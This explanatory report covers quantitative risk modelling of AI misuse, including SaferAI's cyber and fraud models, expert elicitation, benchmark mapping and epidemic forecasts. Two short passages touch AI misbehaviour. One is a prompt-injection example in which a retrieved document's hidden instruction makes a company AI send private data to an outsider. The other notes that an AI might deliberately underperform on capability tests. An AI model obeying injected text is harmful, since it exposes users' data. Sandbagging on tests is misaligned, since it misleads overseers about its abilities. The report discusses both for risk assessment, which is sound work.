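The third row contains near misses, which a fault tree for lost money would not count. The analyst can use them to check the model. If banks stop 1,400 of these payments instead of 600, at least one of the model's numbers is wrong. Near misses can also be a warning. Paté-Cornell recalls that several preceded BP's 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, and that the crew hoped a catastrophe would not happen on their watch because none had happened yet.

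### Shared causes and Bayesian networks

Suppose a company has two safeguards against false requests, and each fails on 10% of them. If the failures are independent, 1% of false requests get past both safeguards. If both safeguards run on the same AI model and fail on the same requests, 10% get through. Paté-Cornell advises engineers to make the failures of backup systems as independent as possible, and to consider outside events, such as earthquakes and floods, that can hit every part of a system at once.

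Most real cases fall between these extremes and can be represented with a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to the things they influence. The analyst gives each item a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Here, the fraudster's skill could be a shared cause, with an arrow to each safeguard. Suppose skilled fraudsters send 10% of the requests, and each safeguard fails on 55% of those requests and 5% of the rest.

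One safeguard fails: 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 10%

Both safeguards fail: 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25%

Each safeguard is as reliable as before, but more than three times as many requests get through as would if the failures were independent. Analysts can also use the network to update probabilities in light of evidence. Once the first safeguard has failed, the probability that the fraudster is skilled rises from 10% to 55%, and the probability that the second safeguard will fail rises from 10% to 32.5%.

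Murray and colleagues build their models as Bayesian networks that contain parts of fault and event trees. They considered methods that follow a system through time, but these need many quantities that researchers can rarely observe.

### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published a method that combines these tools. It has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
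2. Break each scenario down into numbers that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those numbers for a world without AI, which gives the baseline risk.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its scores on standard tests.
5. Estimate how an AI system with those abilities would change each number, usually by asking experts.
6. Combine the numbers into an estimate of the total harm.

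#### Choosing scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) defines each cyber crime scenario by its actor, target and vector (the type of attack). The researchers' initial lists allowed 560 combinations, too many to model in detail, so they kept nine. They favoured attacks that were common in historical records, and removed near duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. Two of the nine differ mainly in whether a ransomware gang attacks small or large companies. Comparing them can show whether AI lets attackers move on to richer and better-defended victims.

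The researchers also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably. This is a sensible way to look for danger, but the average increase across the nine scenarios is therefore not an estimate for cyber crime as a whole.

#### Deciding when to stop dividing

Murray and colleagues begin with four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the loss from each success. They separate actors from attempts because AI may attract new criminals as well as speed up existing ones. They then divide the probability of success into steps.

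Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of a particular AI ability. They also show where a safeguard would help most. But dividing a step can make the estimate worse. An expert who estimates a broad step can draw on everything they know about how it usually goes, whereas an estimate built from specific routes misses any route the analyst didn't list. Experts may also imagine different routes when they estimate the parts, so the combined numbers may not describe any real attack. Small errors also compound. If a step has five parts that each succeed 80% of the time, the whole step succeeds 33% of the time, but an expert who guesses 70% for each part would get 17%.

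The researchers generally stop dividing an attack into smaller steps when an expert can estimate every step and the steps cover the different ways in which AI could help. They leave a step whole if they have records of how often it succeeds but not of how it succeeds. They also leave out steps that an attack doesn't need. If 70% of fraudsters research a company before contacting it, adding research as a step would cut the estimated loss by 30%, even though some fraudsters succeed without it.

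For the cyber models, the researchers took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions into 14 tactics. They decided against modelling an attack on one typical computer network, because networks vary widely and data on any particular set-up are scarce. Some tactics, such as gathering information about a target, rarely fail outright but can be done well or badly. In some models, the researchers set the probability of success for such a tactic to 100% and let good preparation raise the probabilities for later steps.

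The analyst also has to define what counts as one attempt, because a criminal may run a single campaign that reaches thousands of companies. If the fraud model counted a campaign against 100 companies as one attempt, but its step probabilities applied to a single company, it would understate the loss by a factor of 100.

### The fraud model with and without AI

Here is the full fraud model, with invented numbers.

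| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 200 | 260 | 1.3 |
| Attempts by each fraudster in a year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Request reaches the payments department | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Company approves the payment | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Bank fails to stop it | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Loss from each success | $250,000 | $275,000 | 1.1 |
| **Expected loss in a year** | **$100 million** | **$257.4 million** | **2.574** |

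Without AI, the fraudsters make 200 × 50 = 10,000 attempts. Each succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04, so 400 attempts succeed, causing $100 million in losses. With AI, they make 15,600 attempts with a success probability of 0.06, and 936 succeed. The marginal risk is $157.4 million a year. No single estimate rises by more than 30%, but the combined increases multiply the loss by more than two and a half.

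#### Dividing up the increase

If the factors are changed one at a time, the amount of the increase attributed to each depends on the order of the changes. Raising the number of fraudsters first adds $30 million to the original loss of $100 million. Raising it last adds $59.4 million, because the other changes have already increased the loss to $198 million.

Logarithms solve this problem by turning multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 2.574 is the sum of the logarithms of the four factors' increases, whatever their order.

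| Factor | Multiplied by | Natural logarithm | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fraudsters | 1.3 | 0.262 | 28% |
| Attempts by each | 1.2 | 0.182 | 19% |
| Probability of success | 1.5 | 0.405 | 43% |
| Loss from each success | 1.1 | 0.095 | 10% |
| **Total** | **2.574** | **0.945** | **100%** |

In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues derive this method from Shapley values, a game theory technique that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of the factors. With logarithms, each factor's contribution is the same in every order, so averaging doesn't change it.

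These shares explain the increase, but they are a poor guide to choosing safeguards. The bank's step accounts for none of the increase because AI does not affect it in this model. Yet if banks halved their failure rate from 0.4 to 0.2, the loss would fall by $128.7 million, whereas cancelling AI's whole effect on the number of attempts would reduce it by only $42.9 million.

### Why best guesses can understate the loss

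The fraud model uses a single best guess for each number, but an expert may be very unsure. Suppose each fraudster makes at least 20 and at most 200 attempts a year, with 50 as the best guess. Murray and colleagues describe such quantities with a PERT distribution, a curve defined by its lowest value a, its most likely value m and its highest value b. Its mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6 = (20 + 4 × 50 + 200) / 6 = 70

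The mean of 70 attempts is above the best guess of 50 because the true number could be as much as 150 higher than the best guess but only 30 lower. Using the mean raises the expected loss without AI from $100 million to $140 million. On this curve, the true number has about a 70% chance of being above 50. It has a 17% chance of being above 100, which would put the loss above $200 million.

The problem gets worse when several estimates are lopsided. Suppose the number of fraudsters is between 100 and 600, with a best guess of 200, and the average loss is between $100,000 and $1 million, with a best guess of $250,000. Their means are 250 and $350,000. If the factors are independent, the expected loss is 250 × 70 × 0.04 × $350,000 = $245 million, almost two and a half times the result of multiplying the best guesses.

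Murray and colleagues ask how confident an expert is that the truth lies between the expert's low and high values, then choose a and b to match. The truth can therefore fall outside those values. For probabilities, they use a beta distribution, which only covers values from 0 to 1.

### Monte Carlo sampling

Multiplying the means gives an average loss but no range. To get a range, the analyst can use Monte Carlo sampling:

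1. Give every uncertain number in the model a distribution.
2. Draw a random value from each distribution, starting with the causes, so that later values can depend on them.
3. Calculate the yearly loss from the values drawn, and record it.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Average the recorded losses, and count how many exceed any amount of interest.

Three draws for the fraud model without AI might look like this.

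| Fraudsters | Attempts by each | Probability of success | Loss from each success | Loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 40 | 0.03 | $200,000 | $43 million |
| 220 | 75 | 0.05 | $300,000 | $248 million |
| 190 | 120 | 0.04 | $260,000 | $237 million |

If 700 of 10,000 draws exceed $500 million, the model puts the chance of an expected loss above that amount at 7%.

When several experts contribute, Murray and colleagues use one randomly chosen expert's values for each draw, because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often. Mixing values from different experts would lose such correlations and usually make the range too narrow.

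Murray and colleagues' sampling covers uncertainty about the numbers, but not luck from one year to the next. Luck matters little for fraud, because 400 separate successes a year largely even out, but it matters a great deal for rare disasters. Suppose experts agree that an event has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would cost $10 billion. Every draw would then give an expected loss of $100 million, but the actual loss in any year would be either nothing or $10 billion. A second round of sampling, which decides whether the event happens, would show this variation. Murray and colleagues mention that option but leave it out to keep the method simple.

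### Where a risk model can go wrong

#### Extreme losses

Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably understates the total risk when a few enormous losses make up much of the average. Suppose 999 in 1,000 successful frauds cost an average of $250,000, and the other one costs $250 million. The average is then about $500,000, and the expected loss without AI is $200 million a year instead of $100 million. An expert who has studied 200 cases has an 82% chance of having seen none of the enormous losses, and so could easily estimate the average at $250,000.

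The researchers recommend modelling extreme losses separately. For fraud, the analyst would estimate how often enormous losses happen and how large they are, then add the result to the ordinary losses. Paté-Cornell accepts that a decision-maker may choose to ignore a rare but serious event, but wants that choice to be explicit.

#### Missing routes and scenarios

Analysts can add a "leak" term to a gate to account for routes that nobody has listed. If unlisted routes give a false request a 5% chance of approval, the probability of approval rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 24%, and the yearly loss without AI rises from $100 million to $120 million. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, but acknowledge that they probably missed some routes.

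A model may also omit whole scenarios. Suppose the fraud model covers only 40% of the fraud losses that would occur without AI, so the full baseline is $250 million. If AI multiplies the omitted losses by the same factor of 2.574, the total with AI is about $644 million. If AI doesn't affect them, the total is about $407 million.

Murray and colleagues admit that their selection favours attacks that have happened before. They argue that entirely new combinations of actor, target and vector will probably make up only a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This is plausible for one year but much less plausible for five. New attacks also have no baseline. If amateurs have never attempted a certain attack, the baseline is zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero, so the analyst has to estimate the number of attempts with AI directly.

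#### Missing connections

The researchers also leave out some links between factors. For example, more criminals may try an attack if it succeeds more often. Multiplying the averages would then give a total that is too low, as in the prompt injection example.

Defenders react as well. If banks responded to the extra fraud by lowering their failure rate from 0.4 to 0.3, the loss with AI would be $193 million. Murray and colleagues held defences fixed in their first cyber models because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Their models also treat each step as either a success or a failure, so they exclude partial successes, such as an intruder getting in but leaving traces that make the next step harder.

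The most serious shared cause may lie outside the attack, in the tests of what the AI can do. The estimates with AI rely on these tests, which may understate its abilities because the testers did not try hard enough or the AI deliberately performed badly. Every estimate that depends on the tests would then be too low, and building more models on the same tests would not help. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh all others if a model included it.

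### A wider search with rougher numbers

SaferAI's method produces detailed estimates for a few scenarios. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues prioritise breadth in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, and they adapt a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft.

Assessors start with a long list of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its affordances (such as the tools and networks it can reach), and the areas of life it could harm. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from what the AI does well and from its mistakes. A fraud could involve both if one AI system writes a convincing request and another wrongly approves it. Assessors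 can also look for pairs of items that are more dangerous together than apart.

They then trace each path forward from the system and backward from the harm. In one example, someone plants a misleading document where a company's AI system will collect it. The system later retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows an instruction hidden in it and sends private data to an outsider.

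#### Bands instead of exact numbers

Wisakanto and colleagues split the likelihood of a scenario into steps, as SaferAI does. A simple version is

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Assessors choose a probability band, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, rather than an exact probability. Most bands are ten times as high as the one below. Assessors also choose one of six severity levels, and a table converts the band and severity level into a risk level from 0 to 9.

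For the fraud model, assessors could treat a year's losses as a single outcome. The baseline loss of $100 million is in the lowest severity level, which starts at $10 million. The $257.4 million loss with AI is in the next level, which runs from $200 million to $7 billion. Both losses are very likely, so the risk level rises from 4 to 5. The risk level would still be 5 if the loss then grew to $6 billion.

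This is the range compression that Cox found in risk matrices. But these bands have defined limits, so readers can infer a rough probability and loss from them. Exact figures would also be hard to defend for an event that has never happened. However, the likelihood scale has an unexplained gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion.

#### Reporting the highest level

When an item on the list has several scenarios, the report shows the highest risk level among them, because an average could hide a severe risk behind many minor ones. But the highest level doesn't show how risks add up, so an item with ten separate scenarios at level 5 gets the same result as an item with only one.

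If members of a team still disagree after discussion, the method uses the highest estimate. This guards against underestimation but makes overestimation more likely. If five assessors each have an independent 20% chance of choosing too high a band, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. An estimate one band too high can overstate the probability tenfold.

#### How well it works

There is still little evidence that the method works. Wisakanto and colleagues report that expert reviewers liked the division into steps and the tracing of paths in both directions, but they leave later studies to test whether different teams reach similar results. The project's web page, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, rates probabilistic risk assessment as the most balanced of the methods it compares, but this is weak evidence because the project is judging its own approach.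 The page also lists weaknesses, including subjective probabilities, high costs and examples that may narrow assessors' thinking.

Murray and colleagues object that the search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. An analyst could keep the work manageable by modelling in detail only the scenarios with the highest risk levels and those whose risk level would change greatly if one uncertain step turned out differently.

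## Getting estimates from experts and benchmark scores

A risk model often needs numbers that nobody has recorded, such as how many more ransomware gangs would form if criminals had a better AI system. Analysts therefore use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates and ranges from specialists. The US nuclear regulator uses it to estimate the risks of power plants. The procedure is structured because experts who simply talk until they agree tend to conform to the group or defer to its most senior member.

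### The IDEA procedure

SaferAI uses a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's answers in between.

1. Each expert studies the evidence and makes estimates alone.
2. The experts compare their answers and reasons in a discussion led by a facilitator.
3. Each expert revises the estimates alone.
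4. The analyst combines the revised estimates mathematically.

The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. The experts don't have to agree at the end of it.

For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how confident they are that the truth lies between the low and high values. Letting experts choose this percentage is meant to make them less overconfident than asking everyone for a 90% range. Suppose an expert's best guess is that a break-in has a 30% chance of success, with a range of 20% to 60%, and the expert is 60% confident in that range. A simple way to turn this into a 90% range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60 = 1.5, which gives 15% to 75%. SaferAI fits a curve to the answers instead.

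The method of combining experts' answers can matter as much as the answers. Suppose 40 experts put the yearly probability of a disaster at 0.3% and six put it at 10%. The median is 0.3%, but the mean is 1.6%. The median is better if the six misread the question, and the mean is better if they may know something the others don't.

### From a benchmark task to a probability

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems. It shows what a system can do, and experts can estimate how that ability would affect real-world risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot study of this approach using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Cybench lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which is a rough measure of difficulty.

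The experts considered a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large US company's systems, and estimated the chance that the group would then succeed in creating and installing malware. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI. The experts looked at five puzzles, one at a time, and estimated what the chance would be if the hardest puzzle the group's AI could solve were the one in front of them. They had 15 minutes for each puzzle, half of it for working alone.

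The experts worked in two separate groups. The table gives the average final estimates for the first four puzzles, from three experts in group A and two in group B.

| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

The researchers combined both groups' estimates and put the chance at 30% to 35% with the AI of early 2025, and at 40% to 65% with an AI that could solve the hardest puzzles. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B argued that writing real malware involves many connected problems, unlike solving isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use AI well.

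Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together, but the gap between the two groups widened. For the 244-minute puzzle, group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before the discussion and from 55% to 60% after it. Group B's two experts started at 32% and 35%, and both ended at 33%. The difference between the group averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Agreement after a discussion is weak evidence that the experts are right, because with only one group, the researchers would have reported a narrow range and missed the main disagreement.

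The study was also very small. Of 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two people's answers because they had misread what was asked. Participants were unsure whether the AI could solve a puzzle reliably or only once, and how well the company defended itself. Some felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty pushed their estimates upwards. Solving time is also a flawed measure of difficulty. One expert in group A gave a lower estimate for the 123-minute puzzle than for the 42-minute one because it seemed more tedious than difficult.

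### Nine experts and one kind of ransomware gang

SaferAI's later cyber study covers whole attacks rather than a single step. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on one of the study's nine scenarios, in which gangs of about ten experienced criminals break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data and encrypt their files. Without AI, the researchers estimate

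10 gangs × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The last factor consists mostly of recovery costs. The average ransom is about $550,000, but only about 30% of victims pay, so the expected ransom is $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs about $650,000.

An outside specialist reviewed each of these baseline models. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, Murray and colleagues altered three of the 12 probabilities in one model, and the reasons given for them, before sending it to an expert. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but only one reviewer was tested, and subtler errors might have gone unnoticed.

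The nine experts then estimated how AI would change ten quantities in the ransomware model at each of five levels of AI ability. Each level was defined by the hardest benchmark task the AI can solve, and this time "can solve" meant succeeding more than nine times in ten. Each expert gave four numbers for each of the 50 estimates, or 200 numbers in each of two rounds. SaferAI estimates that one such exercise costs about $10,000 and takes about eight weeks.

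Some benchmark tasks had little to do with the quantity the experts were estimating. The study used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Neither tests ransom negotiation. The researchers used Cybench for that step because its cryptography puzzles give some idea of how well a gang could encrypt files. The experts disagreed more about the probability for this step than about almost any other, and many found it hard to draw any conclusion from the benchmark.

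They also disagreed about whether AI would create new gangs. Some expected newcomers to reuse old, freely available ransomware. Others argued that the main barrier is gaining other criminals' acceptance, since the ransomware group LockBit had asked new partners for a one-bitcoin deposit.

A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability.

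#### Did the experts know how uncertain they were?

An expert who disagrees with everyone else has reason to doubt their estimate, and should usually give a wider range. To see whether the experts did this, the researchers calculated the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and how far their best guesses were from the group average. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ranges always widened with distance, and 0 would mean no relationship. The results ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts adjusted their ranges well and others hardly at all. This doesn't measure accuracy, because an expert who disagrees with the group may be right.

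The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, while quantities like these have no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew with the AI's ability, as expected for estimates about systems that don't exist yet.

#### Fitting a real AI system to the experts' answers

The experts' answers apply to an imaginary AI that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it. Real systems can fail easier tasks and still solve harder ones. The best BountyBench result the researchers knew of came from an AI agent that solved five tasks. In SaferAI's ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41.

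The researchers added these five ranks and got 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder ones. The ranking is also uncertain, because a language model produced it and one expert checked only some of the tasks.

The researchers call this conversion imperfect. They also point out that nobody had added newer AI systems to the BountyBench results, so their estimates for the AI of October 2025 are probably too low.

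### Simulated experts

Nine models would have required thousands of estimates, far more than nine volunteers could provide, so Murray and colleagues used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, five invented professional profiles, including one of a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them. For each estimate, the language model analysed the benchmark task, then proposed a range, checked it for over- or underconfidence, and considered whether the result was realistic. A human expert reviewed all the values for plausibility.

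In initial checks, the simulated experts distinguished hard tasks from easy ones, and their estimates changed sensibly when the researchers made attackers more skilled or defences stronger. Switching between two benchmarks that measure similar abilities changed the estimates by no more than 3.6 percentage points. These checks show that the estimates are fairly consistent, but they could still all be too high or all be too low.

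The ransomware scenario allows a direct comparison with people. For probabilities, the simulated experts stayed within 6% of the human estimates on average and were never more than 15% away. For quantities, they were up to 70% lower. The totals differed by up to more than a factor of ten, because errors in the same direction multiply. Suppose the simulated experts are 6% lower on each of five probabilities and 50% lower on the number of gangs, the attempts by each gang and the loss from each attack. Their total is then

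0.94⁵ × 0.5³ = 0.09

of the human total, or about 11 times lower.

The table lists some of the simulated experts' estimates for this scenario, each as a most likely value with a 90% range in brackets.

| | Without AI | With the AI of October 2025 | With an AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Chance of spreading through the company's network | 65% | 70% (45% to 86%) | 71% (46% to 89%) |
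| Chance of encrypting the files and disabling backups | 80% | 82% (69% to 93%) | 84% (69% to 95%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $650,000 | $700,000 ($280,000 to $1.8 million) | $760,000 ($380,000 to $1.5 million) |

There are other reasons to trust the simulated experts less than the human ones. They sometimes expected an AI that could solve a harder task to help attackers less than an AI that could solve only easier ones. They agreed with one another more than the human experts did, possibly because all five were profiles of one language model and so were not independent. Their uncertainty also didn't grow steadily with the AI's ability, whereas the human experts' did.

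### Results for the nine scenarios

For seven of the nine scenarios, the models show higher expected losses with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. The largest relative increase is for amateur criminals who send fraudulent emails to redirect payments. The simulated experts reasoned that AI could already write personalised messages and gather information about victims. Expected losses rise further with an AI that can solve all the benchmark tasks.

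In some scenarios the increase comes mainly from more attackers, and in others from attacks succeeding more often or doing more damage. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought that more attempts would make arrest more likely. The models also don't show that AI generally helps weak attackers more than strong ones, and the ransomware models gave no clear sign that gangs would move from small companies to large ones.

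Expected losses fell in two scenarios: espionage by a leading state's cyber unit and ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because the simulated experts thought current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but it is odd for the most capable attackers, who could stop using a tool that didn't help.

The researchers' other explanation is that the simulated experts gave ranges that were too narrow. The ranges without AI often had a long tail of high values that raised the mean. Suppose a quantity without AI has a lowest value of 50, a most likely value of 100 and a highest value of 600. With the formula from the previous section, its mean is (50 + 4 × 100 + 600)/6 = 175. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely value to 110 but gives a range of only 80 to 140, the mean with AI is (80 + 4 × 110 + 140)/6 = 110. The mean falls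 by 37% even though the most likely value rises by 10%.

Besides affecting the two scenarios with falls, narrow ranges would make the increases in the other seven too small, by amounts that depend on how lopsided each baseline was. Estimates from people can have the opposite problem. If the nine experts gave wider ranges than the baseline only because they were unsure, the average loss would rise even if AI had no effect.

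Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, but they think the results can still help compare risks, for example to decide which to tackle first. These comparisons require care because differences between scenarios may come from the width of the ranges rather than from AI.

### Whether events fit the models

Loss records could show that a model is wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage while consistently collected yearly loss figures show no change. When SaferAI published its models, it had not yet compared the predicted effects of AI with incident records.

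The researchers roughly checked the ransomware baseline. In their model, 100 criminals collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. They believe roughly 3,000 people do this kind of work, who would collect $600 million a year at the same rate. Actual ransom payments worldwide in 2024 were an estimated $813 million. The two figures are close enough to make the baseline plausible, but they are not evidence about AI.

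The effect of AI is harder to check because losses vary widely from year to year. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack rose from $1.82 million in 2023 to over $2.7 million in 2024, then fell to $1.53 million in 2025. If AI had raised costs by 20% over that period, the increase would not be detectable in these figures, but a tenfold rise would be obvious. The FBI's 2025 figure for AI-related cybercrime doesn't measure the effect either, because it covers many other crimes and includes some losses that would have happened without AI.

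The models also assume that every attacker in a scenario uses AI without restrictions and that defences stay the same. These assumptions may not hold in any actual year. If losses don't rise as predicted, the experts may have overestimated AI, but it's also possible that gangs were slow to adopt it, that developers' safeguards worked or that companies improved their security. A model that could be tested against next year's losses would need estimates of adoption, safeguards and security improvements.

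Anyone who uses the models now also needs newer benchmark scores. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks it attempted in 2025. At that pace, estimates for "current" AI go out of date within months. Once AI systems can solve nearly all the tasks, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them, and the experts have to start again with a harder one.

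### MIT's ratings of 24 risks

SaferAI examined a few scenarios in detail, while Saeri and colleagues at MIT and other institutions asked experts for much rougher estimates of 24 risks. The experts answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and saw each other's ratings and reasons after each round. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among the five severity levels, so giving 15 points to "catastrophic" meant estimating a 15% probability of that level.

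On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies took no new measures. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. When the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures against AI risks, their estimate for dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, but their estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and at 5% or more for all 24. The researchers didn't specify the measures, so experts may have imagined different policies, and the fall can't be used to estimate the effect of any particular policy.

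These probabilities can't be added up because the categories overlap. For example, an attack with an AI-designed bioweapon could count under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%. If one event could set off every kind of catastrophe, the combined chance might be little more than the highest single figure, 21.5%. The researchers did not ask for a combined estimate.

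Experts can also read the question in different ways. According to MIT FutureTech, the wording was "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over five years. One expert might count only a single disaster that costs $100 billion, while another might add up smaller losses. A kind of fraud that costs $20 billion a year reaches $100 billion in five years without any disaster. The difference matters because the researchers had found that some of the risks cause more than $10 billion in damage every year, which is why they raised the threshold from that amount.

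The choice of experts may have raised the estimates. Of the 826 invitees the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey, and other participants volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI are more likely to accept an invitation or volunteer. The experts also rated only risks in their own fields, where they may be especially worried. As few as 34 experts rated some of the risks.

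The project's website summarizes each set of answers with two numbers, the average severity level and the chance of at least substantial harm. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example in which experts assign 20% to negligible harm, 30% to minor, 30% to substantial, 15% to severe and 5% to catastrophic. The average level is then 2.55 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and the chance of at least substantial harm is 50%. A risk with 45% for negligible, 15% for minor, 10% for substantial and 30% for catastrophic would have the same average and a lower chance of at least substantial harm, 40%, even though a catastrophe would be six times as likely.

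### AI and the risk of an epidemic

A 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, avoids some of these problems by asking about one clearly defined event. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* specifies that the question was about the annual risk in 2028.

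The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The experts then estimated the risk if language models reached several levels of ability. If models matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, the median estimate rose to 1.5%. Since the event involves at least 100,000 deaths, expected deaths from such epidemics would rise from at least 300 a year to at least 1,500.

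A conditional estimate is useful even to people who disagree about how fast AI will improve, because it estimates what would happen if AI reached a given level of capability. But the difference between 0.3% and 1.5% may not be due to AI alone. In a world where language models can match top virologists, other technologies have probably advanced too, and experts may have included that in their estimates.

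*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar numbers with a different method. It combines historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events in a simple model of an attack by one person acting alone. If AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report estimates that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

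Both studies find that AI could make a small risk five to seven times as large. But they cover different attackers and different AI abilities, so neither confirms the other. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) reviewed the bioterrorism report and arrived at similar medians, perhaps partly because they had seen its numbers.

### How well forecasters have predicted AI

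The epidemic will probably not happen in a given year whether the true risk is 0.1% or 5%, so one year's events can't be used to check an estimate of 1.5%. Researchers can instead check the same people's predictions about things that happen sooner.

In 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial to test whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares the results with earlier predictions by forecasters and experts. Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

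If a future trial found that language models made people five times as successful at laboratory work, the participants would expect an outbreak to become only twice as likely. This makes sense, because an attacker would also need materials, a plan and the intention to kill.

Their estimates moved much closer together after they learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts. The trial may have resolved some real disagreements, but the Cybench pilot shows that people's estimates can converge just because they hear each other's views.

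Forecasters have done worse at predicting how fast AI improves. Most participants in the epidemic study didn't expect AI to beat people on the virology test until after 2030, but testing showed it already had. Anyone who used the 0.3% baseline because such an AI seemed years away would have chosen the wrong number. The 1.5% estimate also depended on other abilities, so AI passing this one test doesn't make 1.5% the right number either.

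The record gives some reason to include superforecasters on a panel and to measure AI's abilities rather than ask people to guess them, but it doesn't show who is right about catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give much higher probabilities for extreme events than superforecasters do. They cite forecasting tournaments in which the estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, far below their own experts' figures. But the tournaments' definition of a catastrophe required up to 800 million deaths rather than one million, which could explain most of the gap.

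### Should analysts ask for the outcome directly?

SaferAI asked its experts about the parts of an attack and calculated the yearly loss itself. Critics of the method think SaferAI would get a better answer by describing an AI system in detail and asking the same experts how much damage the system would cause.

They point out that experts can allow for reactions that the model leaves out, such as government intervention if losses get very high. A panel that expects a strong reaction might put next year's losses at $150 million, while a model that assumes fixed defences gives $400 million. The experts would also know more about the AI system than two benchmark scores can show.

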